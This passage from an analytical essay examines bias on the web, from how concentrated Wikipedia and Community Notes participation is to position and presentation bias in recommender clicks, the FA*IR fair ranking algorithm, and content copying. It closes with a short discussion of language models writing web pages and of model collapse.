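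When contributors to the Alda article were ranked by number of edits, seven of the top ten were registered users, most with thousands of edits across the site. When they were ranked by letters contributed, only two of the top ten were registered, and six had made fewer than 25 edits anywhere on Wikipedia. Swartz concluded that insiders tidy up the information that outsiders add.

He ran the program on about 200 articles and then examined the cases that contradicted his theory. In one, a regular editor had translated the text from German; in another, someone had merged existing pages; in a third, the text came from other websites, including the local chamber of commerce site. These were good reasons to discount the exceptions, but he doesn't report checking the articles that fit his theory as closely, even though occasional editors can also paste in borrowed text.

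*Power of the Few vs. Wisdom of the Crowd*, by Kittur, Chi and colleagues, analysed all 58 million revisions up to July 2006 and supports him only in part. Administrators' share of edits fell from 59% in late 2002 to 10% in 2006, mainly because so many occasional editors had joined. But users with more than 10,000 edits still accounted for about 30% of the words added or removed. They added 1.81 words for every word they removed, while users with fewer than 100 edits added only 0.86. These figures contradict Swartz's claim that outsiders provide nearly all of the content.

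Swartz counted text that survived, but only in a small number of articles. Kittur and colleagues covered the whole encyclopedia, but their method counted words as added even if someone deleted them the next day, and it counted a vandal who emptied a long page as a beginner who had removed thousands of words. Both results are compatible with a core of users who do most of the editing and a large crowd that writes a substantial part of the text. Both date from 2006, when many articles on obvious topics were still short.

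More recent studies count edits, the measure Swartz objected to. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) examined articles on conspiracy theories, controversies, cooking and science in more than 150 language editions. Excluding bots, it found that a small group of editors dominated each subject. *Teams without teams* (2026), which also excludes bots, covers 52,437 medical articles in the English edition. About two-thirds of the editors made a single edit, and more than 90% made five or fewer. The remaining editors, fewer than one in ten, must have made at least 60% of the 10.4 million edits.

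*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) followed the English edition until July 2025 and found that a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of coordination and governance work, such as debating policies. These editors may influence even the text that others write, through the encyclopedia's rules.

### Is it still a wise crowd?

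Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper conclude from the small number of top contributors that web content does not meet the conditions of independence and diversity needed for the wisdom of crowds. This idea, popularised by James Surowiecki's 2004 book, is that a large group can judge better than the individuals in it. The game designer Raph Koster gives the usual example in *Wikipedia and Wisdom of Crowds*, where 100 people guess how many beans are in a jar and the average is right even though nobody's guess is.

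Independence means that one person's error tells us nothing about another's. If each of n guesses has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² [1/n + (1 − 1/n) ρ].

With independent errors (ρ = 0), averaging 100 guesses cuts the typical error to a tenth of an individual's. If people overhear each other and ρ rises to 0.2, the typical error of the average stays above about 45% of an individual's, however many people guess.

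Diversity means that people err in different ways. For any set of guesses, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. Suppose a jar holds 100 beans. If two people guess 80 and 130, their average is 105, which is off by five. Two people who both guess 125 are about as accurate individually, but their average is off by 25.

Neither condition depends on how much each person posts. Ten people who post equally often can all be copying the same newspaper, and someone who writes half the posts can still think for herself. The study measured volume and links, but not whether people influenced one another's opinions or whether top contributors held different views from everyone else. It also assumes that the amount of activity is proportional to the wisdom of the crowd, so whoever writes half the posts supplies half the wisdom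 by definition.

When an analyst gives every post equal weight, people who post more count for more. If user i has a share wᵢ of the posts, and users' errors are independent and equally large, the crowd's average is only as accurate as that of 1/Σwᵢ² equally weighted people. For the ten forum members, that number is 4.4. This loss matters in a small group, but Twitter's top contributors alone number 294,230, far more than are needed for independent errors to average out. The danger on Twitter is that the heavy posters share a bias, which averaging doesn't remove.

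An analyst can check for this by counting opinions both by post and by person. Suppose that 70% of top contributors and 50% of other active users favour a new tram line, and that everyone's posts reflect their view. Counting posts gives 60% in favour, because each group wrote half of them. Counting people gives 50.5%, because top contributors are only 2.4% of the users. If the two counts agree, the concentration has barely distorted the estimate. If they differ, counting each person once corrects the estimate for active users, but not for people who never post.

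Those silent people are the strongest argument that the web lacks diversity of opinion, since nobody can average opinions that were never written down. The digital desert, the content that nobody reads, is a weaker argument, because an analyst who downloads every tweet includes those that no follower saw. People whom nobody reads also can't sway anyone, which if anything helps keep opinions independent.

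Wikipedia is poor evidence for or against the theory, because each editor revises the previous editor's work rather than submitting a separate guess to be averaged. Their contributions would depend on one another even if everyone made the same number of edits.

Community Notes, the system on X in which users write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes, is a better test because it combines many people's judgments. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a Gini coefficient of about 0.68 for note writing (0 if everyone writes equally, close to 1 if one person writes everything), although participation has broadened since the early days. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that 20% of raters give about 80% of the ratings, and argues that this concentration reduces the expected diversity of judgments. Baeza-Yates's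 concern applies most directly to a system like this, where a few thousand very active raters with similar views could change the outcome for everyone.

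## Finding and correcting bias in search and recommendation systems

Developers of search engines and recommenders use clicks as an easily collected sign of quality, but clicks also depend on which items the system showed users. Baeza-Yates explained this effect, called presentation bias, in his 2019 keynote at TechSEO Boost, a conference for search marketers, according to Search Engine Journal.

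Suppose a shop sells two equally good kettles, and its recommender shows one to 900 visitors and the other to 100. One in ten visitors clicks on the kettle they see, so the first gets 90 clicks and the second gets 10. If the recommender divides tomorrow's visitors in proportion to today's clicks, it will repeat the 900 to 100 split, even though the kettles are equally good. If it instead shows every visitor the kettle with more clicks, the other can never get the clicks it needs to be shown again. Dividing each kettle's clicks by the number of times it was shown gives 10% for both.

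*Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops* (Çapan, Bozal and colleagues, 2020) simulated this problem and found that models overestimate promoted items when they ignore what the system showed. The simulation confirms that the mechanism works, but not how strong it is on a real site. Baeza-Yates made the same argument in Hannover in 2016, in Vienna in 2017 and at RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, where inovex (2020) noted his warning about vicious feedback loops.

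### From the screen to the click

One can write the chance of a click as a product:

P(click) = P(shown) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(chosen, if noticed)

Presentation bias affects whether the system shows an item at all. A streaming service may offer a viewer hundreds of films out of millions. New films are affected most, because nobody has watched them yet and the service has no data on which to base a recommendation.

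Position bias affects whether a user notices an item. Western readers start at the top left, and eye-tracking images from 2005 show attention concentrated in a triangle there. By 2014 people scanned further down the page, partly because they were used to doing so on phones, so an old estimate of where people look can mislead. Pictures also draw attention to the text beside them. According to Bruns's notes from Hannover, clicks on Google follow a separate curve on each page of results, so an engineer who fits one smooth curve to the first thirty results will misjudge those next to a page break.

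Other people's opinions then influence the choice. Baeza-Yates's example of this social bias is a customer who wants to give a low rating, sees that most others gave a high one, and raises hers because she fears she is too harsh. The shop then counts her rating as an independent opinion. Baeza-Yates (2016), *Data and Algorithmic Bias in the Web*, points out that even options nobody wants can affect the choice. An absurdly expensive kettle can make the one next to it look cheap.

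Users' own habits and beliefs also introduce bias, which Baeza-Yates calls self-selection bias. Some users click eagerly, some never scroll, and many prefer results that agree with their beliefs. Websites sometimes track the mouse pointer as a cheaper substitute for eye tracking, but this works only for people who move the pointer to where they look.

These biases depend on each other, and Baeza-Yates calls the result a cascade. For example, star ratings further down a page can't influence a visitor who doesn't scroll to them. The developer usually sees only whether a visitor clicked, and has to find out why an item got no clicks. If the system never showed the item, it needs to be shown to some users. If people overlooked it, its score needs to be corrected for its position. If they noticed it and didn't want it, its low score is accurate.

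### Correcting clicks for position

Suppose a search engine shows the same page of results 1,000 times. The item in first place gets 100 clicks and the item in fifth place gets 40. To compare them, the engine divides each item's clicks by the number of people who looked at it:

attractiveness = clicks / (showings × share of users who look)

If everyone looks at first place, that item scores 100/1,000, or 10%. If only a fifth of users look at fifth place, 200 people saw the other item and 40 clicked, so it scores 20% and should move up. The conclusion depends on the estimated share of users who look:

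| Assumed share who look at fifth place | Estimated attractiveness of the fifth item |
|---|---|
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 8% |

At 40% the two items tie, and above that the original order was right.

A search engine can get the estimate from eye tracking, which usually involves few people, or from a statistical model of how people read a page. For example, someone who clicks on the sixth result probably passed the fifth. Baeza-Yates's Vienna slides, published by TU Wien Informatics, cite click models by Dupret and Piwowarski (2008) and by Chapelle and Zhang (2009), and work by Joachims and colleagues (2017) on training a ranking algorithm with biased clicks.

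A more direct way to measure the effect of position is to swap results at random. If 10% of users click an item in first place and 2% click it in fifth, it loses four-fifths of its clicks by moving down. Some of that loss may come from trust, because users assume that a higher-ranked item is better. Suppose 40% of users look at fifth place, but those who look are half as likely to click an item there as in first place. If another item in fifth place gets 40 clicks from 1,000 users, correcting with eye-tracking data means dividing by the 400 who looked, which gives 10%. Correcting with the swap results means dividing by 200, a fifth of all users, which gives 20%, the rate the item would get in first place. The swap is therefore better for ranking, even though it doesn't measure where users look.

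If the engine's estimate is that 20% of users look at fifth place when 40% do, it doubles the score of every item that appeared there, and collecting more clicks won't correct the error. An algorithm trained on those scores will also favour similar items. If the engineers kept the predicted click rate, they can catch the mistake once a promoted item reaches first place and 10% of users click on it instead of the predicted 20%. Chance is also a problem far down the list, where a single accidental click counts as a hundred if only one user in a hundred looks at that position.

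### Showing people something untested

No correction works for an item that nobody has seen, because its lack of clicks doesn't show whether users would like it. For these items, Baeza-Yates recommends "explore and exploit", in which the system mixes some new items at random into its usual recommendations, records how users respond, and then uses the results.

Suppose a news site has 10,000 visitors a day and its best story gets clicks from 5% of them. The site shows 500 of those visitors a new story instead. If only 3% click, the site loses ten clicks. If 8% click, it gains 15, and showing the story to everyone would gain 300 a day. With 500 views, the measured rate will typically be off by about one percentage point, which is usually accurate enough to tell 8% from 5%. But if the site gives a hundred new stories five views each, it will learn almost nothing about them.

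In Vienna, Baeza-Yates asked how much exploration is needed to counter presentation bias, and left the question open. The amount depends on how many new items arrive, how much they differ in quality and how long they stay useful, so no single percentage is right for every system. At RecSys, according to inovex, he argued for more exploration without compromising long-term business goals. This is hard because a site that explores loses clicks and advertising money now and gains from its discoveries later, so a team judged on weekly revenue will probably explore too little.

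He also suggests giving more weight to diversity, novelty (items new to the user) and serendipity (items the user welcomes but would not have looked for). A common way to increase diversity is to reduce an item's relevance score if it resembles something higher up the list. Suppose a report on a football match ranks first. A second report on the match has relevance 0.8 and similarity 0.9 to the first, while a report on a local election has relevance 0.6 and similarity 0.1. If the penalty is half the similarity, the second football report scores 0.35 and the election report 0.55, so the election report comes second. Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and although it makes the list less repetitive, it doesn't correct the relevance scores, which may still reflect biased clicks.

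The same approach can bring in local news, which ordinary recommenders neglect because capitals and big cities produce more stories. Baeza-Yates also proposes adapting results to the user's current task instead of their history, to get users out of their bubble. Someone planning a trip to Lisbon can then benefit from what other travellers found useful, and the system needs less personal information about her.

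In 2019 Baeza-Yates told designers to keep users aware of biases and give them more control. A button that shows the opposing view is easy to add, but the people most comfortable in their filter bubble seem the least likely to press it. If few people use the controls, the default settings still determine what most users see.

### Should a website suggest tags?

Baeza-Yates thinks that photo-hosting sites should not recommend tags. For example, a user might upload a picture of a heron and type "bird". The site then suggests "water" and "nature", which other people have used alongside "bird", and she accepts both without ever typing "heron". The algorithm can improve only if people keep adding new tags, but its suggestions give them a reason to stop. In his 2018 article he called this a prolonged hara-kiri, and in Hannover he said the algorithm would kill the folksonomy, the vocabulary that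 users build by tagging.

The argument is plausible, but he offers no measurements for it.

Dirk Bollen and Harry Halpin tested the effect of tag suggestions in 2009 with an experiment in which some users saw none. A few popular tags dominated either way, but suggestions shortened the tail of rare tags. This supports Baeza-Yates's claim that suggestions discourage unusual words, but not that they kill the vocabulary.

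Baeza-Yates gives little weight to the benefits of tag suggestions. Some people would add no tags without them, and a shared vocabulary helps a search for "bicycle" find pictures that their owners might have called "bike". A site could ask users for their own tags before suggesting any, and train its algorithm only on those. Software can now recognise a heron in a picture, so the algorithm depends less on people's tags than it did in 2016.

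### Fair shares at the top of a list

When a list ranks people, a low position can keep someone from getting a job. In *FA\*IR* (2017), Zehlike, Hajian, Baeza-Yates and colleagues looked at search results on XING, a German job site. A search for economists returned one woman in the top ten, although women made up 27% of the top 40. Their algorithm, also called FA\*IR, requires every top portion of a list (the first place, the first two, the first three and so on) to include enough members of a protected group, such as women.

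The employer or the law sets a minimum share p for the protected group. For each top k places in the ranking, FA\*IR counts the protected candidates and calculates the probability of getting that number or fewer if each place went to a protected candidate independently with probability p. The top k places fail the test if this probability is at most the significance level α.

For ten places, a target of 50% and a significance level α of 10%, the test requires at least three protected candidates. Ten fair coin tosses produce two or fewer heads in 56 of 1,024 cases (5.5%), which is below α, and three or fewer in 176 cases (17.2%), which is above it. The same test requires one protected candidate by fourth place, two by seventh and three by ninth.

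To build a list, FA\*IR sorts protected and other candidates separately by score and fills the places from the top. If the minimum requires a protected candidate, FA\*IR takes the highest-scoring one left. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring candidate left in either group.

Testing every portion gives a fair list several chances to fail. With ten places, a list made by fair coin tosses fails at least one test 12.9% of the time instead of 10%. The rate would be 65% if the ten tests were independent, but they overlap because the first nine places, for example, include the first seven. Zehlike and colleagues calculate the overall failure rate, then search for a stricter level for each test that brings the rate back to 10%. For a target of 50%, that level is about 2.1% for a list of 100 and 0.84% for a list of 1,500. Short lists may have no exact solution. With ten places, a level of 7% per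 test fails 11.1% of fair lists and a level of 6% fails 7.5%, and no level gives a failure rate between those two.

The test is lenient on short lists. A site could give women exactly three of the top ten places in every search, well below half, and pass each time, although a fair coin would practically never produce that pattern over a thousand searches. An auditor should therefore also add up the results across lists.

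On longer lists the minimum is closer to the target. In one experiment, the researchers ranked people by COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and selected the 1,000 with the lowest predicted risk. With a target of 50%, FA\*IR raised the share of African Americans from 25% to 46%. A standard measure of overall ranking quality fell only from 1 to 0.986, but the person most harmed by the reordering dropped 319 places.

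Someone still has to choose the group and the target before running the statistical test. Zehlike and colleagues leave this to the user and give the example of Spain, where women must make up at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts. They write that real applications leave no ambiguity about the group or the minimum, which is too optimistic. A recruiter looking for economists could use women's share of the population, of economics graduates or of applicants, and the law may not specify which. This is the problem of the reference population again. The 2017 version also handles only one protected attribute at a time, so a list could include enough women and enough migrants but no migrant women.

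FA\*IR also conflicts with Baeza-Yates's 2019 advice to designers to delete attributes associated with harmful bias, because a company that deletes gender from its records can't check whether its lists are fair to women. It would do better to keep gender for that check and leave it out of the model that scores candidates.

### Did search engines cause the copying?

In his 2018 article, Baeza-Yates supports the idea of second-order bias, in which biased results shape new pages, by citing a study that he says found about 35% of Chilean web content was duplicated. That study, *Genealogical Trees on the Web* (Baeza-Yates, Pereira and Ziviani, 2008), doesn't give that figure in its text. Its main estimate is that 23.7% of new pages in a year reuse text from older ones.

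The 35% may come from their page counts. The 2006 collection had 3.72 million pages, and they dropped about a quarter as too short. The remaining 2.8 million or so contained 1.81 million distinct texts, so about 35% were extra copies. The same calculation gives about 51% for 2004, which doesn't fit the remark on his slides that redundancy grows.

To trace reuse, the researchers compared five snapshots of the Chilean web from 2002 to 2006. They split each page into overlapping sequences of three sentences and counted a new page as a "child" of an older one if the two shared at least 20% of these sequences. For 2005, they found 95,400 children of Chilean pages, about 10% of the new texts, and another 25,300 with parents only in Spain. They estimated that a further 97,200 had parents in other Spanish-speaking countries, assuming that Chileans copied from those countries' sites at the same rate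 as from Spanish ones. Almost half of the 23.7% therefore depends on that assumption, although the researchers consider the total a lower bound.

They then ran the million most frequent queries from a Chilean search engine's 2004 log and looked at the top five results. On average, a page appeared for 0.38 different queries, while a page that another site later copied for the first time appeared for 0.87. Copied pages also got more clicks. The researchers concluded that some publishers used search engines to find text to reuse, and that search rankings therefore bias part of the web's content.

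This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a clear, useful page may attract both links, which raise its ranking, and copiers who found it through a friend or a newsletter. Two sites may also have copied the same press release from somewhere else. The pages returned most often were not the most copied. The researchers suggest this is because copiers use more specific queries. They may be right, but the logs don't record whether anyone who clicked on a page later copied it. A better test would be to change the ranking at random and check whether the promoted pages are copied more.

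Copiers also rarely linked to their sources. Between consecutive snapshots, only one in 35 to one in 209 copied pages received a link from a copy on another site. Copying may therefore spread a page's sentences without raising its rank through links. Baeza-Yates and colleagues also cite Fortunato and others, who found that popular sites get far less traffic than one would expect if search engines simply made popular sites more popular.

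### When a language model writes the new page

In the feedback loop Baeza-Yates describes, a person writes the new page. A language model can now search, read the top results and write the post, and it can do so for thousands of people at once. Human bloggers choose different pages and add something of their own. If many people rely on one model, its biases can affect far more of the new text than any single blogger's could.

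The text may also end up in the training data of later models. Suppose a sentence appears once in a collection of a million, and someone creates a new collection by drawing a million sentences at random from the old one, allowing repeats. The sentence has a 37% chance of disappearing, and if it does, later collections drawn from the new one can't recover it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models similarly lost the rarer parts of the original data.

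This result depends on whether the original data is kept. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models collapsed when each model generation's output replaced the original data, but not when developers added the output to the original data. The web is closer to the second case, since much of the older human writing is still available and developers can filter what they add.

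However, the balance of opinion can shift even when the old text is kept. In the cycle-lane example, every original page stayed online, but 25 new posts raised the opposing share from 60% to 64%. If a model wrote 100 such posts, the share would reach 70%.
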